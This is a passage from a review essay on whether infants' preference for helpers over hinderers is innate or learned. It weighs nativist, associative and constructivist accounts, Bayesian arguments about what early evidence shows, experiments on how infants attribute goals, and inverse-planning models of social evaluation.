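utility = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × the sum, over all other people, of (α × that person's welfare)

Gamma (γ), between 0 and 1, is how much the agent cares about others as opposed to itself. Each other person has their own alpha (α), which is how much the agent cares about that person in particular. Nobody could learn a separate alpha for everyone they might meet, so the model derives it from a few general principles:

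α = φ + the sum of the weights on the principles that apply to that person

The principles cover kin, members of one's own group, all people, partners in a reciprocal relationship, and members of a wider cooperative community. Gamma is 1 minus a further weight, the weight on the self. Phi (φ) is any personal attachment that the principles don't account for.

The weights affect whom an agent helps. An agent might put 0.4 on itself, 0.3 on kin, 0.2 on its group and 0.1 on all people, so that gamma is 0.6. (These numbers are invented too.) It can give up 1 unit of welfare so that someone else gains 4. If the other person is its sister, who belongs to the same group, alpha is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. Helping her is then worth 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 0.6 × 4 = 1.04, more than the 0 it gets from doing nothing. For a stranger from another group, alpha is only 0.1, and helping is worth −0.16. If the weights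 were instead 0.1 on kin, 0.1 on the group and 0.4 on all people, helping the stranger would be worth 0.56, and the agent would probably do it.

The learner works backwards through this calculation, inferring the weights from the choices it sees, which is a form of inverse planning. It considers many possible sets of weights and favours those that would make the observed choices likely. The model is *hierarchical* because the learner also estimates what is typical of each group, so it can use evidence about one member to learn about the rest. In simulations with 20 artificial agents, learners saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by their relatives and their own group. They soon inferred the weights of these agents but remained quite uncertain about outsiders.

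Knowing what other people value is different from sharing their values. Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, draws a similar distinction between learning *about* others and learning *from* them, in which the learner acquires their competence. In the model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, a learner starts to share others' values through an attachment to a caregiver. It moves its own weights towards those of the people it values, in proportion to how much it values them. If the caregiver cares about the group, the learner comes to care about it too, and then begins to absorb the other members' weights. A strongly attached learner ends up with weights close to its caregiver's, while a weaker attachment leaves them nearer the group's average.

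Copying can't explain why children sometimes reject the values they grew up with. Constructivists say that nativist and socialization theories both fail to explain this. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore also let the learner adjust its weights to fit its own feelings. Their example is Huckleberry Finn, who becomes fond of Jim, a runaway slave, and finds that his principles give Jim far less weight than he feels Jim deserves. He can remove the conflict by giving more weight to people outside his group. But the modellers set these attachments by hand, so the simulations show what follows from a new attachment, not why a child would form one.

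This learner starts with a great deal: the utility calculation, the ability to tell who is kin and who belongs to which group, and an attachment to its caregiver. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave open whether sensitivity to the principles is innate or learned, but they treat the inclination to give other people's welfare *some* weight as part of a universal human core, which is close to Hamlin's claim.

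The model doesn't specify the age at which a child could learn the weights. Each simulated observation is a decision in which the learner knows what everyone stood to gain or lose, and a six-month-old has surely not followed 500 of those. Children also don't combine the principles as their culture does until well after infancy. So the model is more plausible as an account of how children come to care about some people more than others. If six-month-olds do prefer helpers, this preference could come from the part of the model that its designers took as given.

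### Whether infants have enough to learn from

Nativists object that young infants have had too little relevant experience. Hamlin writes in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* that their opportunity for moral learning is "limited at best". Woo and colleagues add that babies are much less able than older children to internalise or construct norms.

Dahl and Killen reply that almost any social interaction is morally relevant experience. From the day babies are born, people feed them and comfort them when they cry, and a baby who had none of this would not develop at all.

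The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of experience, since a three-month-old has had almost no moral instruction but plenty of care. The reply therefore answers the claim that infants have nothing to learn from, but it doesn't yet explain what they learn. To get from being comforted to liking a puppet that returns a bear's ball, an infant has to see the two acts as similar, even though one was done for the infant and the other for a stranger. If infants learn this from experience, those with different experience should evaluate others differently. *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* (Zeng, Gill and Sommerville, 2026) reports a link with social contact, but the evidence comes from exploratory analyses of children aged one to two.

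Another objection is that infants succeed with characters they have never met. This is weak evidence against association, because infants can form a new association while they watch the show. It is also compatible with Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' account, because a learner that knows how much someone cares about kin can predict how that person will treat a cousin the learner has never seen.

The objection is stronger when it concerns new *kinds* of event. Infants have also preferred helpers in the ball and box shows, where no climber bounces. Scarf and colleagues answer that these shows contain other striking events, which might also drive infants' choices. That is possible, but they would need to identify such an event in each show and explain why it stops affecting infants' choices when an inanimate claw replaces the protagonist. A single learned idea, that one individual is getting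 another what it wanted, would explain the choices in all the shows more simply. Learning theorists would then have to explain how babies acquire that idea by five months.

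## Deciding what would show that the capacity is innate

The case for an innate basis relies heavily on how young the infants are. Rottman and Young, in *Mechanisms of Moral Development*, cite infants' preference for prosocial characters as a sign that moral concepts emerge without relevant experience. To judge that inference, we need a clear definition of "innate" and some idea of how quickly a baby could have learned the same preference.

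### Early and innate are different

Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, reject the simplest definition of "innate", which is "present at birth", partly because learning starts in the womb. In a 1986 experiment by Anthony DeCasper and Melanie Spence, newborns preferred a story passage that their mothers had read aloud late in pregnancy. Nobody would call that preference innate, because the babies had learned it before birth.

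Early learning is also easy to miss. Mallard ducklings recognise the call of adult mallards soon after hatching, but they recognise it better if they have heard their own calls inside the egg. A researcher who tested them only after hatching might conclude that they needed no experience. Some learning after birth is also very fast. Young birds imprint on a parent soon after they hatch, and the animal they follow depends on what they happened to see.

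The definition also excludes traits that most people would call innate, such as puberty and much of the sexual and parental behaviour that appears only in adulthood. Spelke describes a clearer case, from experiments with a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass laid over a drop. Cats raised in the dark at first walked over the shallow and deep sides equally. Within days, as their sight improved, they began to avoid the deep side, even though every step they had taken on the glass had been safe. They needed light for their vision to mature, but they can't have learned from the glass that drops are dangerous.

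Appearing at a predictable age doesn't show that a preference is innate either. Almost every baby spends its first months with people who feed it and pick it up, so a learned preference could appear at about the same age in all of them.

### What else the word can mean

Many philosophers have therefore tried to define innateness by how a trait develops. In *Innateness and Canalization*, André Ariew uses an idea from the biologist C. H. Waddington, who pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. The deeper the valley, the harder it is to knock the ball off course. A trait is *canalised* if it develops the same way in different environments, and for Ariew it is innate to the extent that it is canalised. A liking for helpers would then be innate to the extent that babies develop it whatever their upbringing.

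However, a trait can be canalised against one kind of experience and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) gives the example of the brown-headed cowbird. The songs a young male hears from other males have little effect on his own song, but the way females respond to him has a considerable effect. A baby's liking for helpers might likewise develop with or without siblings, but still depend on someone coming when the baby cries. The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill suggests that researchers always name the environments they have in mind.

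Stability across environments can also come from learning. As the philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out, people everywhere come to believe that water quenches thirst, because it does so everywhere.

Richard Samuels instead considers a psychological trait innate if no psychological process, such as perception, conditioning or inference, explains how a person acquired it, though biology may. A personality change caused by a head injury would meet this condition, so Samuels adds that the trait must develop under normal conditions. Philosophers disagree about what counts as normal. Ritchie, in *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, thinks the plain definition "not learned" is good enough. He argues that odd cases such as brain damage don't matter because neither side proposes them as the starting point for a child's learning.

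Other critics would rather drop the word "innate". Mameli and Bateson examined 26 candidate definitions and found no obvious flaw in eight of them, including "typical of the species", "a Darwinian adaptation" and "insensitive to certain environmental changes". They found no good evidence that these properties occur together, so a researcher who shows that a trait has one of them cannot assume it has the rest. Paul Griffiths blames this easy mistake on an intuitive belief that each species has a hidden essence that makes its members what they are.

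The evidence for his diagnosis comes from surveys in which people judged whether a bird's song was innate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people tended to say yes if the song was typical of the species, fixed in development, or useful, even when it lacked the other two properties. Scientists did the same, although few took part. People were also less willing to call a behaviour innate if it was morally bad. Readers may therefore accept a built-in liking for helpers more readily than a built-in liking for bullies, even on the same evidence.

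"Not learned" is the most useful sense of "innate" for choosing between accounts of infants' preferences, because the two sides disagree about learning. Nobody disputes that something is unlearned. In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) use the term *acquisition base* for all the unlearned psychological structures from which learning begins. Some of these structures may not be evident at birth. The two sides disagree about whether the acquisition base includes anything specific to helping and harming, or only perception, general learning and perhaps an interest in people.

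### Whether children could have learned it from what they see

Nativists have a standard argument for putting more into the acquisition base, called the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*:

1. Children have some capacity by a certain age.
2. To acquire it by general learning, they would need certain evidence.
3. They have not met that evidence by that age.
4. So they must have some unlearned knowledge, or a way of learning, that is specific to that kind of capacity.

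Linguists developed the argument for grammar. In "I'll play with this red ball and you can play with that one", adults take "one" to mean *red ball*. Ritchie describes a study in which researchers searched recordings of adults talking to children and found hardly any sentences from which a child could learn this. Yet when 18-month-olds heard "a yellow bottle" and then "another one", their gaze suggested they were looking for another *yellow* bottle.

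Prinz (2007), in *Is morality innate*, lists several theorists who have proposed a similar faculty for acquiring moral norms. They often use the trolley problem as an example. Most adults think it permissible to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a man in front of it to save the five. Many cannot say why. Rottman and Young report that three- to five-year-olds draw the same distinction in simplified versions. If parents can't state the principle behind the distinction, they presumably didn't teach it.

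Prinz objects that children get plenty of moral training. Parents punish, withdraw affection and point out the victim's distress, which teaches children to feel bad about certain acts. Shaun Nichols, another philosopher, notes that adults explicitly tell children what not to do, but rarely teach grammar this way. Nichols also thinks distress at other people's suffering could make rules against harm feel special. That distress might be innate without being a moral principle.

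Some of Rottman and Young's own evidence helps these critics. Preschoolers judge an unfamiliar action wrong when they hear that it made somebody cry, but tend not to when adults merely forbid it and nobody gets upset. Children can evidently infer a moral rule from who gets hurt. As for the trolley problem, adults scold children for pushing people far more often than for pulling levers, so a child could learn a rule against pushing from examples, even if no adult ever stated the rule.

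Nobody has scolded a five-month-old for pushing, so neither Prinz nor Nichols explains the preferences babies have at that age. But the poverty argument is also weakest at that age, because nobody has established step 3. The linguists could count the informative sentences in their recordings. To do the same for helping, someone would have to film what babies see in their first five months and count how often one person helps another get what they want. Step 2 is also uncertain, because if simple association is enough to form the preference, the experiment itself supplies the evidence.

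### The objection that nothing is simply innate

In *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), like Dahl and Killen, reject the division between innate and learned. They belong to the developmental systems tradition, whose followers trace how each trait develops from conception onwards. An ability that works at birth still had to develop, and calling it innate doesn't explain how. If an animal raised without a particular experience still develops an ability, this shows only that the ability doesn't require that experience, since others may have mattered. In 1921, the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo similarly complained that the word "instinct" discouraged people from looking for learning early in life.

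Spelke replies that Moore and Lewkowicz set an impossible standard by wanting researchers to treat all stimulation as potentially crucial until they have ruled it out. No experiment can remove every source of stimulation, she argues, because an animal needs a beating heart, and the heartbeat is itself stimulation. She says good experiments test a claim against alternatives that are reasonable given what is already known. She also rejects their definition of learning as functional change that results from experience, because a concussion would then count as learning. She considers a system learned if informative encounters with the things it represents have shaped it.

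Spelke's reply is enough to keep the question open. Many people propose that babies learn to like helpers from being cared for, which researchers can test, whereas nobody seriously proposes that they learn it from a heartbeat. Still, Moore and Lewkowicz are right about the limits of a deprivation experiment. If babies who had received very different care all preferred helpers equally, the preference would not depend on those differences, but it could still depend on something all the babies had shared.

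The mallard ducklings don't fit neatly into either account. The calls they make inside the egg are quite unlike the adult call, so hearing them doesn't teach the ducklings what adults sound like, but it isn't just a general requirement for growth, like nourishment, either. Experience may prepare a baby to like helpers in a similarly indirect way. A baby that has often reached for a toy and got it hasn't seen anyone help by doing so, but it may find it easier to follow someone else's attempt to get something.

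### How far an early age should shift belief

Bayes' rule tells us how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. For two rival hypotheses, it can take this form:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the preference is innate ÷ chance of the evidence if it is learned)

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose someone starts at even odds between the two accounts, then learns that a sound experiment has found the preference at five months. An innate preference might have only a 60% chance of showing by that age, because innate traits can mature late. If learning is slow, a learned preference might have a 10% chance of showing by then. The finding would then multiply the odds of innateness by 6, raising the person's belief in it from 50% to 86%. If learning is fast, a learned preference might have a 50% chance of showing by five months, and the same finding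 would raise that belief only to about 55%.

| How fast infants learn | Chance of a learned preference by five months | Belief in innateness afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 10% | 86% |
| Equally likely to be slow or fast | 30% | 67% |
| Fast | 50% | 55% |

The middle row probably describes most readers. They should move towards innateness, but they should also become more confident that if the preference is learned, infants learn such things fast. The probability of that has risen from 50% to 83%. Measuring directly how fast infants can pick up a new social preference would therefore help, perhaps as much as repeating the experiment with younger babies.

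Suppose an innate preference has a 30% chance of showing in newborns in the first few days, and a learned one only 2%. Finding a preference would then raise belief that the capacity is innate from 50% to 94%, while not finding one would lower it only to 42%. But this assumes that the experiment never detects a preference that isn't there. If it does so in 10% of the cases where no preference is present, a positive result raises belief to just 76%. Experimental error becomes a serious alternative explanation when every account makes the result unlikely.

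### What each account predicts

The table below lists what each account predicts for age and five other kinds of evidence. Proponents have stated some of these predictions, and the rest are what their accounts most naturally imply. "Construction" refers to the constructivists' account.

| Evidence | Moral core | Spelke's core knowledge | Simple association | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset at birth | Possible but not required | Interest in agents and in social engagement, but no evaluation of helping | No preference, unless newborns can learn it during the show | Interest in people, but no evaluation of helping |
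| Variation with experience | Basic preference survives large differences in care; its details change | Core systems stay the same; evaluation depends on what infants have learned about people | Choices follow the events in the show; earlier care need not matter | Evaluation depends on how caregivers and infants interact |
| Uniformity across cultures | Same basic preference everywhere in infancy | Same core systems; evaluations differ if infants learn different things | Same wherever infants enjoy the same events | Similar where early interactions are similar |
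| Specificity to social events | Preference only when there is someone to help or hinder | Before about 10 months, a response to capable agents or to engagement, not to helping | Any pleasant event will do, social or not | Depends on which interactions the infant has taken part in |
| Transfer to new cases | Immediate, even when the new kind of help looks different | Before about 10 months, only where cues of agency or engagement carry over | Only where the new show shares the pleasant event | Narrow at first, broader with experience |
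| Model without a moral prior | Fails on the experience a real infant has | Succeeds if it starts with the core systems, otherwise fails | Succeeds with very little data | Succeeds if it can interact with others, perhaps not by watching alone |

Two other nativist views, Baillargeon's and Thomas's, share some of the predictions in the moral core column. But Baillargeon's predictions are more about what infants expect than whom they prefer, and Thomas's are more about particular relationships than general character.

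Uniformity across cultures does little to separate the accounts, because people everywhere could learn the same thing from common experience, as they do about water. Diversity is also hard to interpret. Kelly and Stich (2008), in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, note that every known society has norms, that the norms differ dramatically, and that children acquire the ones around them whatever their biological ancestry. They take this to suggest innate machinery for *acquiring* norms. A nativist of this kind can therefore expect moral diversity. Rottman and Young allow for diversity in another way, by comparing moral intuitions to taste buds. Children like sugar with hardly any teaching, but they usually need encouragement to like coffee.

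Specificity is more useful, especially in very young babies. In older infants it may be the result of practice, since babies have had a lot of practice with people by ten months. Ritchie describes a dispute over a brain region that responds strongly to faces. Some researchers think it is specialised for faces, but others have found similar activity when people look at things they have become expert in, which might mean that the region serves expertise in general.

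The best way to distinguish the moral core account from simple association is probably to test whether infants' preferences transfer to new kinds of helping, because the two accounts' predictions differ most there. Suppose infants had only ever seen characters hand things over, but immediately preferred a character who moved an obstacle out of someone's way. Simple association would not easily explain this preference unless the two events shared some pleasant feature. The result still wouldn't show that the capacity is innate, since infants might have learned a general idea of getting what one wants and applied it to others.

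### What it costs to find no preference

A null result in infants aged 5 to 10 months, such as the one from 37 laboratories, weakens the moral core account most, because Hamlin and her colleagues rely on positive results at these ages. They could say that the core matures later, as innate traits often do. But infants would then have more time to learn, so Hamlin and her colleagues would lose their best argument for the core, which is that social evaluation appears before infants have had much chance to learn it.

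Baillargeon's account is weakened less, because an infant can expect fairness without reaching for the fair character. Infants' apparent lack of surprise at hindering is a bigger problem for it. Thomas's account is also weakened less, because an infant can recognize that two characters have a close relationship without wanting either of them.

A null result at six months would hardly count against Spelke's account. She thinks infants under about 10 months don't understand helping, and with a null result she would no longer have to explain why they prefer helpers anyway. It wouldn't count against the constructivists either, because they date moral judgment to the third year or later. Any result at six months, positive or null, also tells us little about the model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, which doesn't specify a developmental timetable.

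The association account is easier to challenge with a null result. If infants learn from the show itself, and the helper appears with an event they enjoy more, they should come to prefer the helper. If they don't, Scarf and colleagues would have to say whether the infants did not enjoy the event, did not connect it with the helper, or did not express the connection by reaching.

Defenders of an early preference can also reply, often fairly, that infants have the competence but didn't show it. Spelke gives the example of babies who tumble down a slope. They may misjudge how steep it is, or see the slope correctly but not know how to get down it, or know how but lack the strength. They may even know that they lack the skill and want to try anyway. We can't tell which from the tumble alone. Similarly, a baby who doesn't reach for the helper may be tired, wary or unable to remember who did what.

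The claim that something hid the infants' preference remains testable as long as its defenders name the obstacle and predict what removing it will do. If wariness of strangers hid the preference, it should reappear when a parent offers the puppets. If infants had forgotten which character was which, they should also fail to recognise the helper in a simple memory test. And if reaching is too crude a measure, the same infants should look longer at the helper.

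The innateness theory becomes untestable when its defenders decide what kept infants from showing the preference only after seeing the result, and choose another obstacle when removing the first makes no difference. They also can't count a positive result as support without counting a null result as evidence against the theory. Suppose a reader thinks the two accounts equally likely, and gives an innate preference a 60% chance of showing at five months and a learned one 30%. Finding the preference raises the reader's belief in innateness to 67%, so failing to find it must lower that belief to 36%. Someone who thinks an innate preference could easily go undetected at that age should lower the 60% figure. If they lower it to 30%, neither result would change their belief in innateness.

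## Checking that infants see a goal being helped or blocked

Pushing a climber up a hill helps only if the climber was trying to get up. Infants who perceived only three shapes bumping into each other might still prefer one, but that preference would not be social evaluation. So before researchers can ask whether social evaluation is innate, they need evidence of goal attribution, meaning that infants see a movement as directed at an outcome rather than as mere motion.

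### Explaining an action by where it leads

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that infants take a *teleological stance*, a tendency to explain actions by their outcomes. According to *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003), infants treat the outcome of an action as its goal only if the action is an efficient way to reach it given the constraints of the situation, such as a barrier. Adults reason similarly. We assume that someone driving a corkscrew into a full bottle wants the wine, but we would look for another explanation if the bottle were empty.

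The assumption that agents act efficiently lets an infant predict an action from the goal and the obstacles, or infer the goal from the action and the obstacles. Formal models of goals and effort have since made this assumption precise. Infants may even infer an obstacle they can't see. In one of Csibra's animations, a ball jumped over a spot hidden by a screen. When the screen was removed, 12-month-olds looked longer if there was nothing behind it than if there was a block, as though they had assumed the ball was jumping over something.

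Infants don't need to think about minds to see a goal being helped or blocked. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) illustrate this with two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its result, whereas "It wanted to be on the other side" adds a desire. Csibra and Gergely think infants begin with the first kind of explanation, though they concede that their experiments can't exclude the second. One reason to separate the two is that autistic people often find it hard to attribute mental states but, according to Csibra, attribute goals to animated shapes much as other people do.

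The teleological stance doesn't account for an agent's mistaken beliefs about its situation, so it can't explain why eight-month-olds would prefer a character who wrongly believed it was helping. Infants need something closer to an understanding of minds for that preference, but not to see that a climber is trying to get up a hill.

### The ball that jumped over a barrier

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, habituated 12-month-olds to an animation in which a small circle reached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. They then removed the rectangle and showed two test events, one in which the small circle jumped as before and one in which it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the unnecessary jump.

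Later work found the same pattern at nine months. Six-month-olds watched the animation too, but Csibra claims the effect only for the older groups. The hill experiment included six-month-olds, so these results leave open whether infants that age saw a goal in it.

To test whether infants just find jumping more interesting, the experimenters habituated other infants to a circle that jumped even though the rectangle was behind it and blocked nothing. These infants then saw the same two test events and did not look longer at the jump. Visual novelty can't explain the original result either, because the jump was familiar and the straight path was new.

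The control does not rule out a simpler explanation. The infants in the main experiment had always seen the jump with a rectangle in the middle, so they may have noticed only that the two no longer appeared together. The experiment with the screen is harder to explain this way, since those infants had not seen a block before the screen came away. Even so, a 12-month-old may have learned from everyday life that things usually jump *over* something.

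*What do infants understand of others' action?* (2014) objects more generally that so-called action understanding is a mixture of association and prediction mechanisms. An infant might predict that things travel straight when the way is clear, without any notion of a goal. But evaluating help takes more than prediction. An infant who merely expected the climber to reach the top should find hindering surprising but have no reason to dislike the hinderer, and infants don't reliably look longer at hindering, as they should if it surprised them.

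Other evidence that infants are interested in efficiency doesn't depend on looking times. Csibra reports a study in which 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light with her forehead. Infants tend to copy this odd action when the adult's hands are free. Only a minority copied it when she was using her hands to hold a blanket around herself, presumably because they saw that she had used her head for lack of a free hand.

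### The hand that reached for a toy

In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward published a different test of what infants take the goal of an action to be. An actor repeatedly reached for one of two toys, for example a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. After the infants had habituated, the toys swapped places. The actor then reached either to the old place, grasping the other toy, or to the new place, grasping the same toy. Infants of six and nine months looked longer when the actor grasped the other toy. Five-month-olds showed a weaker version of the pattern.

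Woodward also replaced the arm with an inanimate object of about the same size, which touched the toy. Nine-month-olds then didn't look longer at the change of toy. Neither did six-month-olds when an inanimate object with finger-like parts grasped the toy.

Csibra thinks this experiment shows less than it seems to, because infants might link a hand with a toy without thinking that the hand moved *in order to* get the toy. Nothing stood in the hand's way, so the experiment didn't test whether infants cared about efficiency.

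However, if infants were only associating the hand with the toy, they should do so at least as easily when there is only one toy. In several studies, a second toy appeared only at the test, and infants between about 3.5 and 12.5 months did not look longer when the agent went for it. They seem to need to see the agent go for one toy instead of another, which makes sense if they are working out what it prefers.

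A related worry is that a grasp simply draws infants' attention to the toy. Woodward replies that infants' responses depend on whether the agent seems animate and the action seems directed at a goal, so repeated contact alone does not explain them.

Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) also point out that an actor who always picks the bear over the ball may want the bear or may want to avoid the ball. This ambiguity matters for what infants understand about goals, but it does little to weaken the hill experiment, because pushing the climber up helps it whether it wants to reach the top or get away from the bottom.

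### What the goal does in a helping show

The hill show is more demanding than these experiments in one respect, because the climber never reaches its goal on hindering trials. Csibra reports that 12-month-olds who watched a large ball chase a small one looked longer if the large ball later passed the small one instead of stopping beside it. They had never seen it catch the small ball, so they must have inferred the goal. In another test, 18-month-olds who saw an adult try and fail to do something carried out the intended action themselves, but 12-month-olds did not. The hill show is easier than these two tests in that infants see the climber reach the top on helping trials, so they can assume it has the same goal on hindering trials.

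The direction of the climber's eyes can also indicate its goal to infants. In experiments Hamlin ran in response to Scarf and colleagues, infants aged 6 to 11 months preferred the character that pushed the climber up only when the climber's eyes pointed toward the hilltop, whether or not the climber bounced.

Hamlin argues that Scarf and colleagues got their results because the climber in their videos didn't seem to be trying to reach the top. Its pupils slid downhill, it moved at a steady speed instead of struggling, and it kept rising between the helper's bumps. It also started down before the hinderer touched it. Infants who saw no goal might have chosen the character associated with bouncing instead. But this explanation also has a problem, because infants in Hamlin's own laboratory watched those videos and did not favour that character.

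The evidence about gaze also calls for some caution. Even in Hamlin's cleanest comparison, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time. The result is also hard to reconcile with Csibra's 2003 conclusion that there was no evidence that infants up to 12 months infer goals from acts such as looking. Either infants can use gaze earlier than Csibra thought, or the loose pupils affected their responses for some other reason.

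Brandon Woo and Spelke provided stronger evidence in 2023 by changing what the protagonist seemed to want while keeping the acts of helping the same. A bear repeatedly tried to open one of two boxes, which held different toys. Two rabbits took turns helping it lift the lid, and the bear then grasped the toy inside. A pair of hands then swapped the toys. One rabbit opened the box that the bear had struggled with, and the other opened the box that now held the toy the bear had grasped. The show ended before the bear reacted.

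Of 24 fifteen-month-olds, 21 reached for the rabbit that had given the bear access to its toy, whereas 20 of 24 eight-month-olds reached for the rabbit that had opened the old box. The younger infants may have preferred that rabbit because it imitated the bear. But infants of that age tend to mistake the first step of a two-step action for its goal, so they may have thought the bear wanted the box open.

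To find out, Woo and Spelke showed other eight-month-olds a bear that took its toy directly from an open box. When a hand then moved the toy out, infants looked longer if the bear jumped into the empty box (9.9 seconds) than if it went to the toy (7.5 seconds), so they had apparently understood that it wanted the toy. After the same introduction, 16 more infants saw the toys swapped and the rabbits open the boxes. They preferred the rabbit that gave access to the toy, looking at it for 12.3 seconds and at the other for 8.7. Another 24 infants showed the same preference when each rabbit left as soon as it had opened a box, which made it unlikely that the rabbit wanted the toy for itself.

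So eight-month-olds favoured the rabbit that merely repeated an action when they probably took that action to be the goal, but favoured the other rabbit when they could see that the goal was the toy. A general liking for rabbits that open boxes can't explain this reversal. The comparison is imperfect because the first group reached for puppets in a laboratory, while the later groups looked at screens at home. There was also no hinderer. Woo and Spelke acknowledge that infants might have favoured the more competent rabbit, or responded to what each rabbit achieved without considering its intentions.

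Infants may also use the hill events to predict what the *climber* will do next. In *Attribution of Dispositional States by 12-Month-Olds*, Kuhlmeier, Wynn and Bloom (2003) showed infants a ball that one shape helped up a hill and another hindered. The ball then approached one of the two shapes in a new setting without the hill. Infants looked longer when it approached the helper. Ten-month-olds in the 2007 study instead looked longer when the climber approached the hinderer. Both results suggest that infants connected the approach with what had happened on the hill. But a longer look could mean surprise in one study and interest in an approach that made sense in the other, so it is hard to tell which approach the infants expected.

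### Why goal attribution leaves the question of origins open

Infants might be born ready to see goals or might learn to. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* (Király, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2003) contrasts two views. On the narrower view, infants of six and nine months attribute goals only to very familiar actions such as grasping, which would fit with learning from experience. On the teleological view, they attribute goals to any behaviour with the right cues. Infants' success with jumping circles favours the teleological view, but a nine-month-old could have learned a general rule from nine months of watching people avoid obstacles.

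Three-month-olds provide a better test because they cannot yet reach for things themselves. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) tested 152 of them across five experiments. Infants who had watched someone reach over a barrier expected a direct reach once the barrier was gone, but only if the person's touch had seemed to make the object change. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) then tested what goal three-month-olds attribute to a reach. After an actor had always reached for the same toy in the same place, the toys swapped places. Infants showed no expectation about whether she would reach for the same toy or the same place, looking at the two outcomes for 22.00 and 22.02 seconds.

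The results changed when the actor's behaviour was more informative. Infants who saw an actor follow one toy from place to place looked longer when the actor switched toys (13.2 seconds against 9.5). Infants who saw an actor reach to one place, whatever was there, looked longer when the actor switched places (13.2 against 7.3). Infants did not infer a goal when the actor's hand just fell on the toy.

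These infants picked up a particular person's goal within minutes, before they could reach for anything themselves. That counts against the idea that babies must act on their own goals before they can recognise other people's. In *Knowing before doing*, a pooled analysis of such studies, Liu and Almeida (2022) note that training with sticky mittens, which let infants pick up toys, leads them to expect reaching to be goal-directed, but that under some conditions they expect this without training. These findings don't show that goal attribution is innate, because three-month-olds have already seen people reach for things many times.

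Infants could have an innate sense of goals and still learn to evaluate others. A baby might be born able to see that a climber wants to reach the top, then learn to like helpers because people have often handed it what it wanted. Conversely, a liking for helpers could be innate but have no effect until the infant learns to recognise what others are trying to do.

For the same reason, a change in whom infants prefer may not be a change in how they evaluate others. The 8- and 15-month-olds who chose different rabbits may both have liked the rabbit that gave the bear what it wanted, and differed only in what they thought the bear wanted.

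### What to check in a helping study

The protagonist needs a clear goal that it has not yet achieved, and the infants have to recognise that goal. Biro, Csibra and Gergely, in *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, list several cues that can help, including movement that starts by itself, different paths to the same end, and adjustment to the situation. The hill show offers little variety, because the climber makes the same attempts on the same slope each time. For the youngest infants, the climber's goal may be as ambiguous as that of an actor who always reaches for one toy in one place.

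The best check is a separate looking-time test like Woo and Spelke's, in which the protagonist is free to pursue its goal or do something else. If infants look equally long at both actions, there is no evidence that infants recognised the goal, and a null result in the helping test is then weak evidence about evaluation. The helping test is also suspect if the protagonist reaches its goal without help or turns back before anyone interferes.

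The helper and hinderer should make matching movements, as the two rabbits did when each grasped the lid of a box and opened it. On the hill, the helper always pushes up and the hinderer always pushes down, so infants might prefer the helper only because of the direction it pushes. Researchers could test this by showing some infants a climber that is trying to get *down*. If those infants still preferred the character that pushes up, they would be responding to the movement. A similar problem arises if the protagonist reacts differently to the two events, such as by bouncing after only one of them.

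An inanimate control repeats the show with an object that has no goal, and the preference should disappear. The object must not behave as though it had a goal, because infants may attribute goals even to things that look lifeless. *Twelve-month-old infants rationally attribute goals to inanimate objects* describes an experiment in which a circle moved towards a toy, either by itself or after a push from a rod. Csibra reports that 12-month-olds were readier to attribute goals to objects that moved by themselves, but still tended to do so for launched objects if their movement looked efficient. The block in the 2007 control avoided this problem by never moving on its own. But it also had no eyes and never struggled, so we can't tell from this control which of these differences mattered.

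Finding no preference in a small control group is weak evidence that infants have none. If 64% of infants really favoured the upward pusher with an inanimate block, a test of 16 infants would miss this preference at the usual 5% significance threshold almost nine times in ten. Researchers should therefore compare the two conditions directly, as the 37 laboratories did.

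## Modelling the judgment as inference from costs, goals and beliefs

Even when infants see that the climber wants to reach the top, they still have to work out whether another character is pushing it to help or for some other reason. Some researchers build computational models of how an observer could infer the motive that best explains an action. To write such a model, they have to state everything an infant would need to know, which a verbal theory can leave vague.

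### Working back from an action to a motive

*Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) proposed that people infer goals by reversing the process of planning. Planners choose actions that serve their goals, so an observer who sees an action can work out which goals would have made it a sensible choice. The teleological stance relies on a similar assumption, that agents act efficiently, and inverse planning adds probabilities. AI researchers use a closely related method, inverse reinforcement learning, to infer what people value from what they do.

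Bayes' rule gives the observer's conclusion:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is the prior, meaning how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand. P(action | goal) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to act in this way. To estimate it, the observer needs some theory of how agents choose, and most of these models use the *softmax* rule:

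P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × utility of the action, given the goal)

Agents who follow this rule usually take the best action, and they make large mistakes less often than small ones. Beta (β) sets how reliable they are. When β is 0, they choose at random, and when it is very high, they almost always choose the best action.

These two formulas are enough for goals such as reaching a toy. Helping is more complicated, because what a helper does depends on what somebody else wants. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, therefore made the protagonist's reward part of the helper's utility:

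utility = ρ × (protagonist's expected reward) − cost of the action

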